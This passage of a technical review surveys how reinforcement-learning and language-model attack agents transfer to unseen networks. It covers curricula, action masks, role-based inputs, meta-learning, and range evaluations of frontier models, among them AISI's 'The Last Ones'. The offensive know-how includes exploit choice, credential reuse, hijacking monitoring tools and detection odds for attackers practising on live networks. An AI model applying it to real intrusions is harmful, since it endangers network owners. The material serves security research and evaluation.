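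Replay may still help cyber agents despite this finding, but the reason for any success is unclear. At the May workshop, Simon and colleagues attributed PLR's advantage in dense networks to its ability to replay networks with fewer reachable hosts. A score that favours networks the agent can already solve might have the same effect as one that measures regret. Researchers could check by recording which networks PLR replays, or by selecting for learnability directly. In Rutherford and colleagues' tests, selecting for learnability beat domain randomisation, PLR and ACCEL in four navigation and puzzle environments.

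### Sparse training for dense networks

The NASimJax experiment compares domain randomisation, PLR, robust PLR and ACCEL. Simon and colleagues used each method to train two kinds of agent, one with ordinary PPO and one with an added LSTM, a type of neural network that carries a memory from step to step. For each method, kind of agent and network size, they trained at three densities with five random seeds, which produced 360 trained agents in total. They then froze each agent's policy and tested it at five densities, on 50 networks per density.

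| Hosts | Subnets | Training steps | Densities for training and testing | Densities for testing only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7 | 100 million | 0.06, 0.15, 0.24 | 0.115, 0.195 |
| 26 | 10 | 500 million | 0.04, 0.12, 0.20 | 0.08, 0.16 |
| 40 | 16 | 1 billion | 0.03, 0.09, 0.15 | 0.06, 0.12 |

An experiment of this size needs a fast simulator. NASimJax runs on graphics processors and reached four million steps per second in a speed test on a small network, about 80 times as many as NASim.

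With 16 hosts, neither the method nor the training density made much difference. With 26 and 40 hosts, agents trained at the lowest density did best at every test density, including densities far higher than any they had trained on. This held for all four methods, with and without the LSTM.

Training at the highest density hurt every method, though by very different amounts. The win rates below are averages over all five test densities.

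| Hosts | Training density | Method | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | 0.20 | Domain randomisation | 29% |
| 26 | 0.20 | Domain randomisation with LSTM | 19% |
| 26 | 0.20 | PLR, robust PLR and ACCEL, with LSTM | Above 90% each |
| 40 | 0.15 | PLR with LSTM | 72% |
| 40 | 0.15 | Robust PLR with LSTM | 55% |
| 40 | 0.15 | ACCEL with LSTM | 31% |

Simon and colleagues attribute both results to the order in which agents learn. Attacks in sparse networks are short, so an agent early in training sometimes wins by luck and can learn from the win. What it learns then helps it in the larger networks that the generator occasionally produces. In dense networks almost every attack is long, so an agent early in training rarely wins. Replay methods can overcome this by storing the easier networks and returning to them.

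If this explanation is right, domain randomisation's 29 per cent mainly reflects a failure to learn rather than a failure to transfer. The average includes the density the agents trained on, and an agent that had mastered dense networks should have managed the sparser ones reasonably well. More training might have helped, since every method had the same fixed number of steps. Simon and colleagues recommend training on sparse networks even when the agent will face dense ones. They didn't compare this with mixing densities, or with starting sparse and raising the density as the agent improves.

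Sparse training also wasn't best for every agent design. At the May workshop, Simon and colleagues presented an agent that first chooses a host and then an action for that host. On 26-host networks with domain randomisation, it won 82 per cent of episodes when tested at the density it was trained on, compared with 66 per cent for an agent that chose from one long list. It did best across the test densities after training at the middle density, 0.12. Simon and colleagues suggest that the two-step choice made exploration more efficient, so the agent depended less on easy networks.

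ACCEL's design may explain its poor result on 40 hosts. It makes small edits to turn easy networks into slightly harder ones, so it has little to work with when the generator produces almost no easy networks. The original method avoided this problem by starting with empty rooms, and starting with very sparse networks might help here. But the edits may not fully explain the result. After separate tuning, ACCEL with an LSTM used a different estimate of regret from PLR on networks of this size. Without the LSTM, ACCEL led in most of the 40-host settings and trailed by only about five points at the highest density.

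The 40-host networks were hard even when density did not change. After a billion steps of domain randomisation at density 0.09, ordinary PPO won about 15 per cent of episodes in new networks of the same density. PQN, a form of Q-learning designed to run many simulations in parallel, won about 37 per cent. Simon and colleagues say that neither method learned a meaningful policy. At this size, an agent may score low on unseen networks for reasons that have little to do with their being unseen.

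Density was the only setting that changed, and it also affects the length of the attack. Agents trained with 16 hosts were not tested with 40, and no agent was tested on a new operating system or service. The experiment therefore shows transfer from small, simple attacks to larger ones of the same kind. This is still useful, because an agent can train on easy cases that take little compute and then move on to harder ones.

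### How the action mask removes the need to scan

NASimJax uses action masking, which removes certain actions before the agent chooses one. It removes actions against hosts that the agent hasn't found or can't reach. It also removes exploits and actions for gaining administrator rights if they don't match the target's operating system and services.

The mask gives the agent information that a real intruder would have to discover. In the earlier example with six possible exploits, it leaves only the one that works, so the agent can use that exploit at once, for a penalty of 3, even in a network it has never seen. Agents don't need to scan a host for its operating system, services or processes. The mask therefore removes much of the uncertainty that Ghosh and colleagues argue makes new networks difficult. Agents still have to scan subnets to find hosts, and they don't know in advance where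 the targets are or how the subnets connect.

Simon and colleagues use the mask so that the agent doesn't waste training on actions that can't succeed. But they leave in actions that fail because the agent lacks the necessary rights on a host, since it can learn about those from its observations. They could have left in the mismatched exploits for the same reason, because the agent can find out what a host runs by scanning it. A fairer mask would remove an exploit only after the agent's scans had ruled it out.

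All the methods had the same mask, so it doesn't favour PLR over domain randomisation. But an agent that won 90 per cent of episodes with the mask could do much worse without it, particularly if it had never learned to scan hosts. Testing the trained agents again with the fairer mask would show how much they relied on the original one.

### A record of past scans

StochNASim doesn't remove exploits that are bound to fail, so scanning is worthwhile there. Each observation contains only the result of the latest action, so the agent also needs to remember earlier results. Simon and colleagues compared five versions of PPO. One had no memory, one received a fixed number of recent observations, one had an LSTM, and one had a transformer, the type of neural network behind large language models. The fifth kept a simple record of everything its scans had found and received it with the latest observation.

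The record is a table of what scans have found, with a row for each host and a column for each property. Every entry starts at 0. When a scan finds a property on a host, the matching entry becomes 1 and stays at 1 for the rest of the episode.

The agent with the record learned fastest and achieved the highest returns. It needed about one million training steps, compared with two million for the transformer and four million for the others. Each design had 250 tuning trials, so poor tuning is unlikely to explain the differences.

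Measuring only the steps per attack would have hidden much of the difference. The agents with the record, the transformer and the recent observations all reached the goal in about 15 to 20 steps. But the transformer agent hardly scanned and tried every exploit in turn, while the agent with the record scanned first and then chose an exploit that fitted. Their returns differed because each exploit lowered the return three times as much as a scan. In a real network, a string of failed exploits would also be more likely to attract attention.

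The NASimJax results complicate the conclusion that a simple record is enough. All the agents there had such a record, and adding an LSTM still raised the win rate in almost every setting. The 2025 study compared the record and the LSTM as alternatives and never combined them. One possible reason for the improvement is that an LSTM can in principle remember which actions have failed and which services the agent has already looked for. The record stores what scans have found but not which actions have failed, and it shows zero both for a service that a scan has shown to be absent and for one the agent has never looked for.

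The record also stays accurate only if the network doesn't change during an episode. If an administrator shuts down a machine or closes a route, the old entry remains and the agent may keep using it to plan. Simon and colleagues expect hand-designed records to become brittle in such networks and would prefer agents that learn what to remember, although the LSTM and transformer agents in their tests learned this poorly.

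## Designing agents that carry over: what they see and whether they may learn on arrival

Better training networks help only if the agent's design lets it reuse what it learned in them. Much depends on how the designer describes a network to the agent. The description should leave out whatever changes between networks and keep whatever matters to the attack. The designer also has to decide whether the agent may keep learning in a new network, which can make up for a poor description but takes many attempts.

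### Replacing addresses with roles

In concept mapping, a program between the agent and the network replaces every address with a role. Lukáš and colleagues used it for the concept-based agent in their renumbering test. The six-host company can serve as an example, at the point where the attacker controls one office computer and has just scanned the server subnet.

1. The program gives each known machine a role, based on whether it is inside the company, whether the agent controls it, and which services the agent has found on it. The office computer at 10.0.1.11 becomes "controlled machine". The web server at 10.0.2.21 and the file server at 10.0.2.22 both become "unexamined machine", because the agent hasn't listed their services yet.
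2. The agent looks up this situation in its Q-table, which contains only roles. The action with the highest value is "from a controlled machine, list the services of an unexamined machine".
3. The program finds the machines that fit these roles, picks 10.0.2.21 as the target, and sends the real action to the simulator.

The web server's role then changes to "uncontrolled machine with a web service", and the agent can choose to exploit that service. If the company moves the web server to 172.16.6.21, the machine still gets the same role, so the agent can use the values it learned before the move.

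Roles can also stop matching when a network changes. Lukáš and colleagues name a role after the machine's open ports, as in "host0-port22/TCP". If the company moves its web application to another port, the web server gets a role that isn't in the table. They also describe each subnet by the number of hosts the agent knows there, so twenty new laptops would change the description once the agent had scanned the client subnet. A Q-table needs an exact match, so either change can leave the agent with no learned values, as new addresses do when the table identifies machines by address.

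### When two machines share a role

When several machines have the same role, the program typically picks one at random. This often does little harm. For example, if only the web server has a flaw and the program picks the file server first, the agent wastes one action. Listing the file server's services also changes its role, so the two machines no longer share one.

The tie does more harm when the agent's discoveries don't distinguish the machines. Suppose the company has a spare database server with the same services as the main one but no customer records, and the agent controls both. It searches them and finds the records. Lukáš and colleagues attach discovered data to a role, so the agent sees only that "a controlled database server" has the records, not which one. When it tries to send them out, the program picks the spare half the time, and the action then fails.

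A program that picks at random each time takes n attempts on average to find the right machine among n lookalikes, or (n + 1)/2 if it rules out each machine it has tried. With ten lookalikes, the averages are 10 and 5.5. One of the concept-based agent's hand-written rules forbids repeating an action with the same source role, target role and action type, so if two machines share a role, one failure on the wrong machine would also rule out the right one.

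Numbering the machines distinguishes them, but a number that depends on the order of a list is an identifier and has the problems described earlier. It is safer to add the missing fact to the role, as in "controlled database server with the records". The program could also record which machines it has already tried, without showing the agent their addresses.

*Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks* (Dudman and Bull, 2025) uses a different rule for TERLA, an automated defender. TERLA selects one of five actions, each given as a description such as "re-image the most compromised host", and software applies it to the first host that fits. The choice of host is repeatable but depends on the order in which the software lists the hosts.

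### Continuous descriptions of hosts and vulnerabilities

A Q-table treats two situations as either identical or unrelated, whereas embeddings can represent degrees of similarity by giving similar things similar vectors (lists of numbers). *Scalable and Generalizable RL Agents for Attack Path Discovery* (Terranova, Lahmadi and Chrisment, 2025) uses embeddings for both hosts and vulnerabilities. Terranova and colleagues' 2024 agent could already handle networks of any size but needed retraining for new vulnerabilities.

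The 2025 agent runs in C-CyberBattleSim, an extension of CyberBattleSim that generates networks from data on real services and vulnerabilities. A page of the simulator's documentation, C-CyberBattleSim's *DRL Agent Spaces*, explains how the agent chooses an action:

1. A graph autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress a graph into a few numbers, produces a vector of length p for each visible host and another for the visible network as a whole.
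2. A language model converts the written description of each vulnerability into a vector of length q.
3. The agent receives the network's vector and outputs a longer one that describes the action it wants. This covers the source host, the target host, the vulnerability and the type of outcome.
4. The program finds the available action whose vector is closest, and carries it out.

The output has 2p + q + |O| numbers, where |O| is the number of outcome types. Its length doesn't depend on the number of hosts or vulnerabilities. For 50 hosts and 829 vulnerabilities, a neural network with a separate output for every action would need more than two million outputs (50 × 50 × 829) per outcome type.

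This design may let the agent exploit flaws it has never encountered, because a new flaw's vector should be close to that of a familiar flaw with a similar description. But two flaws with similar descriptions can differ in something crucial, such as whether the attacker must log in first. The search for the closest action also always returns an action, even when none of those available resembles the one the agent specified.

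Terranova and colleagues tested their agents in 800 simulated networks, with vulnerabilities drawn from a set of 829 real ones. Agents trained in simpler networks averaged a generalisation score of 89 per cent in more complex ones. On scans of real and emulated networks, agents trained in simulation achieved 75 per cent of the score of agents trained on the scans themselves.

These results cover both new networks and new selections of vulnerabilities, which few tests of attackers have done. However, the 75 per cent is relative to the score of an agent trained on the scans. If that agent took over 60 per cent of the hosts, for example, 75 per cent of its score would be 45 per cent of the hosts. Training on a scan presumably means training in a simulation built from it, so the test is better evidence of how agents handle realistic mixes of machines than of whether exploits work on those machines.

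Terranova and colleagues report that their agents with continuous inputs and actions scaled 9.3 times better than agents with discrete ones, although Becker and colleagues had warned that continuous inputs and actions might reduce an agent's performance.

Embeddings can still encode addresses, as the DDQN agent in the renumbering test showed. C-CyberBattleSim's embeddings don't depend on the order of the hosts, but whether they ignore addresses depends on which facts about each host go into the autoencoder. The documentation suggests removing actions that involve vulnerabilities a host doesn't have. The action mask in NASimJax spares the agent some of its reconnaissance, and an evaluator should check that removing these actions doesn't do the same.

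### Graph networks and entity-based networks

A graph neural network represents each host as a node and each connection as a link. Every host starts with a vector of facts about it, such as its services and whether the agent controls it. The network then updates each vector using those of the neighbouring hosts:

h(v) ← f( h(v), Σ h(u) )

Here h(v) is the vector for host v, the sum runs over its neighbours u, and f is a small neural network with the same parameters for every host. After one update, the web server's vector reflects the machines it connects to, and after two it also reflects their neighbours. The order in which the hosts are listed has no effect, because a sum doesn't depend on order. Extra hosts don't need extra parameters. The size-invariant attacker of Janisch and colleagues shares parameters between hosts in a similar way.

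By contrast, a defender that receives the hosts in a fixed order can fail when that order changes, even if the network stays the same. Ramamurthy and Dhir (2025) report in *General Autonomous Cybersecurity Defense* that just reordering the hosts made such a defender underperform in its own training scenario.

An entity-based network takes in a list of things, in this case hosts, and needs no fixed number of them. Symes Thompson, Mavroudis and colleagues (2024), in *Entity-based Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defence*, used a transformer, which lets the vector for each host draw on the vectors for all the others. To choose a target, the network compares a query vector q with a key vector k for each host:

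P(host i) = exp(q · kᵢ / √d) / Σ exp(q · kⱼ / √d)

The sum runs over all hosts j, and d is the length of the vectors. A new host adds another term to the sum.

They trained defenders on randomly connected networks of 10, 20 or 40 hosts, with a new network in every episode. They then froze one defender trained at each network size and tested it on 1,000 new networks of each size. A score of 100 means the attacker never held a host.

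| Training size | Score with 10 hosts | Score with 20 hosts | Score with 40 hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hosts | 93.8 | 96.3 | 97.6 |
| 20 hosts | 93.8 | 96.2 | 95.5 |
| 40 hosts | 92.8 | 96.3 | 97.6 |

The scores are comparable only within a column, because the same attacker takes a smaller share of a larger network. The defender trained on 10 hosts did as well on 40 hosts as the defender trained on 40. An ordinary neural network with fixed inputs struggled to learn when the connections between hosts changed every episode.

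The averages don't show some rare failures. On 10-host networks, the defender trained on 40 hosts had the same median score as the others, but its worst episode scored 16.1. The defenders trained on smaller networks scored at least 91 in every episode.

The TERLA defender uses a graph network. Dudman and Bull tested it in the fourth CAGE challenge, where five defenders protect parts of a network that differ in size and layout. A single TERLA agent copied to all five parts scored −2,048, compared with −2,773 for five separately trained TERLA agents, −2,825 for five ordinary PPO agents and −6,650 for no defence. This shows that one policy can serve networks of different sizes, but the single agent had trained in all five parts, so the result doesn't show whether it would transfer to unseen ones.

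### What the defensive results imply for attackers

The mathematics of graph neural networks makes an agent's decisions independent of the order in which hosts are listed, whether the agent attacks or defends. The defenders' scores are weaker evidence of how attackers would perform, because defenders usually see far more of the network.

In the scenario used in *Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees* (Potteiger, Samaddar and Koutsoukos, 2026), the defender sees basic information about every host from the start, while the attacker sees only the machine it has entered and has to discover the rest. A defender's graph therefore shows the layout it has to protect, but an attacker's graph also reflects its own earlier choices. If a poor early scan misses the one server that leads to the target, no calculation on the visible graph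 will restore it.

The defenders' tasks may also need less information than an attack does. Symes Thompson and colleagues gave their defender each host's vulnerability score and compromise status, but not the connections between hosts. That was enough against an attacker that picked its targets at random. An attacker that has to get through a web server to reach a database can't plan its route without knowing which machines connect.

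Some direct evidence for attackers comes from Nyberg and colleagues, who trained one that uses a graph network and uncovers its surroundings step by step. It reached its targets at lower cost than the search methods they compared it with, even in network variants it had not seen. Those variants all came from the same 37-machine network, though, so the result supports transfer between related networks more than to unfamiliar companies' networks.

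### Every discarded detail has a cost

Discarding a detail protects an agent against changes in that detail but also removes any information the detail carried. If a description φ makes two situations look the same, so that φ(s₁) = φ(s₂), the policy has to treat them alike. This does harm when the situations call for different actions, as when only one of two identical-looking servers has the records. Two copies of a network that differ only in their addresses can safely be treated alike, because the same action is best in both.

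Small technical choices, such as how an agent summarises the network, can affect how well it carries over. TERLA adds up the vectors for its hosts, while Ramamurthy and Dhir average them. An average can be the same for one compromised host in ten as for four in forty, so it is less sensitive to network size but can hide how many hosts are compromised. A sum preserves information about that number, but in a larger network it may produce values the agent never met in training.

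Addresses are also useful because they can show which machines are in the same subnet. A designer can keep that information as links between machines in a graph and discard the addresses. Other clues are harder to separate from the addresses. For example, if administrators usually give servers low-numbered addresses, a low number helps an agent find servers in most companies but misleads it in the rest.

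Researchers can therefore test whether to keep a detail by training one agent with it and one without it, on the same networks and for the same number of steps. The difference between their scores on the training networks shows how much the detail helps, and the difference on networks where the detail has changed shows how much leaving it out protects the agent. C-CyberBattleSim's *Training the DRL Agent* describes support for whole-network, host-pair and continuous inputs in one framework, which would make such comparisons easier.

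### Learning a good starting point

An agent that may learn on arrival doesn't need a policy that already works everywhere. It needs one that a little practice can turn into a good policy for the new network. MAML, short for Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning, trains for this directly. Let θ be the agent's parameters and Lᵢ(θ) its loss in training network i, which is low when the agent does well there. The inner update adapts the parameters to one network:

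θᵢ′ = θ − α ∇Lᵢ(θ)

The outer update then changes the shared starting point so that the adapted agents do better:

θ ← θ − β ∇ Σ Lᵢ(θᵢ′)

The gradient ∇ measures how the loss changes with θ, and α and β set the step sizes. In the version Zhou and colleagues use for GAP, the agent plays one batch of episodes, called the support set, for the inner update. The adapted agent then plays a fresh batch, called the query set, for the outer update.

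Reptile has the same inner update but a simpler outer one. It moves the starting point part of the way towards the adapted parameters:

θ ← θ + ε × average of (θᵢ′ − θ)

An example with one parameter, θ, and two training networks shows the difference. The best value of θ is 2 in the first network and 6 in the second, and the loss in each is the squared distance from the best value. The agent starts at θ = 0, and α is 0.4.

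| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient at 0 | −4 | −12 |
| Parameter after the inner update | 1.6 | 4.8 |
| Gradient for MAML's outer update | −0.16 | −0.48 |

With β = 0.5, MAML moves the starting point to 0.32. Reptile averages 1.6 and 4.8 to get 3.2, and with ε = 0.5 it moves halfway there, to 1.6. Reptile's larger move doesn't mean it learns faster, because the step sizes are arbitrary. MAML's gradients are small because it differentiates through the inner update, which corrects most of any error in the starting point. In a real neural network, this requires second derivatives, which take a lot of computation and which Reptile avoids.

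After many rounds, both methods settle at 4 in this example. Without adaptation, this value gives a loss of 4 in each network. One inner update moves it to 2.4 in the first network or 5.6 in the second, reducing the loss to 0.16 in either case. A meta-learning agent can therefore perform poorly in a zero-shot test and still be well prepared to learn.

MAML and Reptile don't always reach the same result when the losses are more complicated. In the renumbering test, Lukáš and colleagues gave both agents the same inputs, neural network and inner update, yet Reptile stayed below the random agent while MAML did much better.

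### What practice on the target costs

In that test, each meta-learning agent played 150 practice ("support") episodes, 50 for each of three inner updates, before 350 scored ones. With up to 100 actions per episode, practice could take 15,000 actions. At the speeds Schwartz measured on virtual machines, 15,000 scans would take about an hour, and 15,000 exploits, at five seconds each, about 21 hours. A real attack would involve both, so the time would fall between these two figures.

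Practising on a live network also risks exposing the attacker. If each episode had an independent 1 per cent chance of alerting the defenders, the attacker would have about a 22 per cent chance of completing 150 episodes unnoticed (0.99¹⁵⁰). In the scenario of Potteiger and colleagues, a defender detects an ordinary exploit 95 per cent of the time and a stealthy one 10 per cent of the time. Even if the attacker used only stealthy exploits, the defender would have about a 90 per cent chance of detecting at least one of the first 22.

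A simulator also resets the network after each episode. An intruder can't reset a real network, so crashed machines stay down and logs of earlier attempts remain. The inner update depends on rewards from the new network, so the attacker also needs a way to tell which attempts went well.

An attacker who could make 150 separate attempts, the number MAML used for practice, might not need adaptation at all. The random agent won 6 per cent of its episodes. At that rate, it would succeed after about 17 attempts on average, and its chance of stealing the data at least once in 150 attempts would be above 99.9 per cent.

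Lukáš and colleagues suggest that meta-learning suits an attacker who expects many related victims but has little time in each network. That could be true if a handful of episodes were enough, but 150 attempts are hard to fit into a short time. That many attempts make more sense on a replica of the target, or in an authorised test whose client accepts the disruption.

An agent's score after 150 support episodes isn't comparable with a zero-shot score, because some of its skill may come from that practice alone. Lukáš and colleagues scored MAML only after adaptation, so their results don't show how much of its performance came from the 150 episodes. A study that trains with MAML can report either kind of score. Zhou and colleagues, for example, trained GAP with MAML but froze it before testing it on altered machines.

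### Plotting performance against experience

The evaluator can make this comparison by plotting the agent's win rate against its experience on the test network. To do this, the evaluator pauses learning at several points, such as after 0, 5, 15, 50, 150 and 500 episodes, and scores a frozen copy of the agent each time. The agent must not learn from the scored episodes.

The most important comparison is with an agent of the same design, tuned with the same care, that starts from scratch on the test network. Suppose the pretrained agent wins 10 per cent of episodes on arrival and 40 per cent after 150 episodes of training there, while the agent from scratch wins 5 per cent after 150 episodes and needs 1,000 to reach 40 per cent. Earlier training has then reduced the training needed on the test network by 850 episodes, despite the poor zero-shot score. If the agent from scratch also reaches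 40 per cent after 150 episodes, the earlier training has given no advantage at that point.

A third curve could show an agent that trained on the same networks with ordinary PPO and then continued learning on the test network. If it improves as quickly as the MAML agent, the benefit comes from training on several networks, not from meta-learning. Frozen agents, such as a role-based one, would appear as horizontal lines, so that readers can see how much practice an adaptive agent needs to overtake them.

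Episodes are a rough measure of experience, because one may last eight actions and another a hundred. The evaluator should also plot the win rate against the total number of actions, and report how many exploits the agent tried and how many failed. The evaluator should test each agent on several unseen networks and reset it to its original trained parameters before each one. Otherwise the agent brings experience from the first test network into the second, and its score there at zero episodes is no longer zero-shot.

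## Testing transfer in agents built on language models

A reinforcement-learning agent starts from random parameters, so its designer can list every network it has trained on. Nobody can make such a list for an agent built on a pretrained language model, because the model has already learned from a vast amount of public text, including software manuals, security advisories and accounts of past intrusions. This earlier training helps explain how ReAct won 95 per cent of its episodes in the renumbering test without training on the task. But it also means the model may already have learned about a network that the agent has never attacked.

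### What counts as unseen

Information about a test network can reach the model in at least four ways.

| Route | Example | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data | Someone published a solution to the practice network before the developer collected the training text | Use private networks, or flaws disclosed after the model's knowledge cutoff |
| Prompt | The designer rewrote the instructions after the agent failed on the test network | Fix the prompt before running the test |
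| Tools | The agent finds the solution through a web search, or finds notes left by an earlier run | Block the internet and reset everything between runs |
| Later training | The developer used the same exercise, or a close copy, for fine-tuning or reinforcement learning | Compare the training exercises with the test |

Even a network that passes all these checks has familiar parts. If someone built the six-host company tomorrow, a language model would already know how its web server software works, and perhaps how to exploit the flaw in it. A human tester would have similar knowledge, so this is no reason to reject the test. The evaluator needs to make sure the model doesn't already know the answer, such as which server has the flaw or where the records are. Anyone claiming transfer should also say whether the arrangement of the machines, the flaws, or both were new to the model.

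The generalisation gap is hard to calculate for these agents because evaluators often can't identify a set of networks that the model has definitely seen. They can instead compare the agent's scores on older public tasks with its scores on newer tasks of similar difficulty. Lower scores on the newer tasks suggest that the model memorised some of the old answers, but only if the newer tasks are no harder.

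### What the model learned after pretraining

A prompted agent uses the model as its developer released it. Its information about the particular task comes from its instructions and the results of its own commands. ReAct works this way, as do the agents in most tests on large practice networks. But the developer may have trained the model on security exercises before releasing it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that the company trains its reasoning models by reinforcement learning, but it describes the training data only in general terms. An outside evaluator therefore can't tell how closely a new test resembles the model's training data.

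Fine-tuning on logs trains a model further on records of earlier attacks, so the networks in those records count as seen networks. LLM-BERT, which learned from logs of five networks, kept its win rate on a sixth, but that network was supposed to differ only in its addresses. Training on more varied records doesn't guarantee broader skill. In *Pentest-R1* (Kong, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a small model trained to imitate records of more than 500 attacks solved no more new tasks than it had before that training.

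Reinforcement learning on the same records worked better. The model that Kong and colleagues call Pentest-R1 started as an open model with eight billion parameters and went through two stages of training:

1. **Learning from walkthroughs.** Kong and colleagues collected public solutions to practice machines, extracted each command and its result, and used another language model to write the reasoning that might have led to the command. This produced about 14,000 steps. At each step, the model earned 1 point for reproducing the expert's command exactly and less for a partial match, with small bonuses for correct formatting.
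2. **Practising on exercises.** The model then attempted capture-the-flag exercises, in which the goal is to find a hidden piece of text called a flag. It earned 1 point for the flag and 0.1 for each valid command, and lost 0.1 for each failed one. An attempt lasted eight turns at most.

Both stages used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model attempts the same task several times, and the program compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. If four attempts earn 1.1, 0.3, 0.1 and −0.3, the average is 0.3, and in the simplest version their advantages, or differences from the average, are 0.8, 0, −0.2 and −0.6. Training then makes the better attempts more likely, with the same kind of limit on large changes as PPO. GRPO uses the group's average instead of the second neural network that PPO uses to estimate the expected reward.

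Kong and colleagues tested the model on two other sets of tasks. AutoPenBench has 33 penetration-testing tasks, and Cybench has 40 tasks from professional capture-the-flag competitions. In the table, a task counts as solved if the model succeeded in at least one of three attempts.

| Training after the base model | AutoPenBench tasks solved | Cybench tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 of 33 | 3 of 40 |
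| Imitation of walkthroughs | 1 of 33 | 3 of 40 |
| Reinforcement learning on walkthroughs | 3 of 33 | 5 of 40 |
| Reinforcement learning on exercises | 3 of 33 | 4 of 40 |
| Both kinds of reinforcement learning | 8 of 33 | 6 of 40 |

The seven extra AutoPenBench tasks are reasonable evidence that the training carried over to new tasks, while the three extra Cybench tasks could easily be luck. The tests allowed 15 or 30 turns, so the model also had to work for longer than in training. But the tasks were similar in kind to the training exercises, and some relied on known flaws that the walkthroughs might also have covered. Kong and colleagues do not describe any check for this overlap. They also report no scores on the training exercises, so the generalisation gap is unknown. Neither benchmark measures how well an agent moves through a large, unfamiliar network.

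General-purpose models have since beaten these scores. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, solves 93 per cent of Cybench on the first attempt, according to company figures cited in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026). Scores this high no longer separate the best models, and evaluators have moved to cyber ranges, which are networks of virtual machines built for practice attacks.

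### One model on eleven networks

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues ran Opus 4.6 on eleven networks, more than most published tests of a single language model use. One was Dante, a commercial training lab run by Hack The Box. Eight came from MHBench, an open-source platform, and two were private ranges designed for military and corporate exercises. The agent started with little more than an address or a range of addresses and had to discover the rest. It succeeded by capturing flags or, on the private ranges, by gaining full control of hosts.

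| Network | Time | Result without a defender |
|---|---|---|
| Dante, 15 machines | 8 hours | 14 of 27 flags |
| Four small and medium MHBench networks | 1 hour each | All 39 flags |
| EnterpriseA (MHBench), 30 hosts | 1 hour | 20 of 30 flags |
| Star (MHBench) | 1 hour | 8 of 25 flags |
| Two other MHBench networks | 1 hour each | None of 70 flags |
| Private company network | 4 hours, best of two sessions | 11 of 13 hosts |
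| Private network of two organisations | About 48 hours over several sessions | 16 hosts |

The figures for the two other MHBench networks can be calculated from the published totals. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues summarise the MHBench result as 67 of 164 flags, or 41 per cent, but the results for individual networks range from 0 to 100 per cent. The biggest networks hold the most flags, so they dominate the total. If each network counts equally, the average is 62 per cent.

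Even within one network, the number of flags captured can be a poor measure of how much an agent discovered. EnterpriseA has ten web servers with the same flaw and ten employee machines that accept the same default password. Once the agent had worked out how to take over one web server and move on to an employee's machine, it could repeat the attack on the others, so its 20 flags reflect only a few discoveries. It missed the other ten because it never found the one connection that led to the databases.

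EnterpriseA and EquifaxSmall, one of the smaller networks, also have much in common. Both have web servers with a flaw in the same software framework, and the same default password gives administrator rights in both. Success on both shows that the agent can handle a new layout and more machines, but is weaker evidence that it can handle unfamiliar software.

The private company network is better evidence of transfer, because its operator has never published it. The agent took over 11 hosts by using default and reused passwords and taking control of the company's own monitoring tools, without exploiting any software flaw. The model's training data probably described such weaknesses, but the agent had to find them in this network and use them in an order that worked.

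The model mattered more than how the agents were organised. On Dante, Opus 4.6 captured 14 valid flags whether it ran as a single agent, several independent agents or a team that could communicate. The older Opus 4.5 captured eight at most, and alias2-mini, a smaller model, captured one. On MHBench, alias2-mini captured none. Technical failures explain some of Opus 4.5's low scores, as eight of its ten single-agent runs stopped early after connections were lost or tools froze.

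### The AI Security Institute's ranges

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested many more models, mostly on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network with about 20 hosts in four subnets. The full attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. A second range, "Cooling Tower", includes industrial control equipment. In both ranges, the agent starts with access to the network, as it does in the six-host example.

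AISI published the first results for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. By May, it had tested a later checkpoint, a version of the same model saved later in development, and published the scores in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. The table also includes results from July and August, in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). CAISI is the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

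| Model | The Last Ones: full solutions | The Last Ones: average progress | Cooling Tower: full solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | None | 16 of 32 steps | None |
| Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | 3 of 10 | 22 of 32 steps | None |
| Mythos Preview, later checkpoint | 6 of 10 | – | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | – | – |
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | – | 11 of 32 steps | – |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 1 of 10 | 17 of 32 steps | – |
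| Most capable US models, July 2026 | Up to 7 of 10 | 28.5 of 32 steps | – |

Two newer models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, nearly complete The Last Ones on average, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

The later checkpoint of Mythos Preview solved The Last Ones twice as often as Cooling Tower. With ten attempts on each, this difference could be due to chance, and two ranges are too few to measure how much a model's success varies between ranges. A range's name may also be a poor guide to what makes it hard. The first checkpoint failed Cooling Tower in the ordinary office part of the network, so we can infer little from that failure about its skill with industrial equipment.

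A model's ranking on isolated tasks doesn't always carry over to a range. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on AISI's shorter tests of single skills, but on the range The Last Ones it got only as far as the older Opus 4.5. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* calls the range results weaker evidence because there are so few ranges. It adds that a model may stall because it can't carry out the next step or because it can't sustain a long plan, and a chart of completed steps doesn't show which.

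The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, on CyScenarioBench, a set of ten multi-stage attacks. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports an average success rate of 59 per cent, compared with 27 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra solved nine of the ten scenarios at least once, while Sol solved six. This suggests that the improvement extended beyond one familiar type of network, although the average doesn't show how much Astra's success varied between scenarios.

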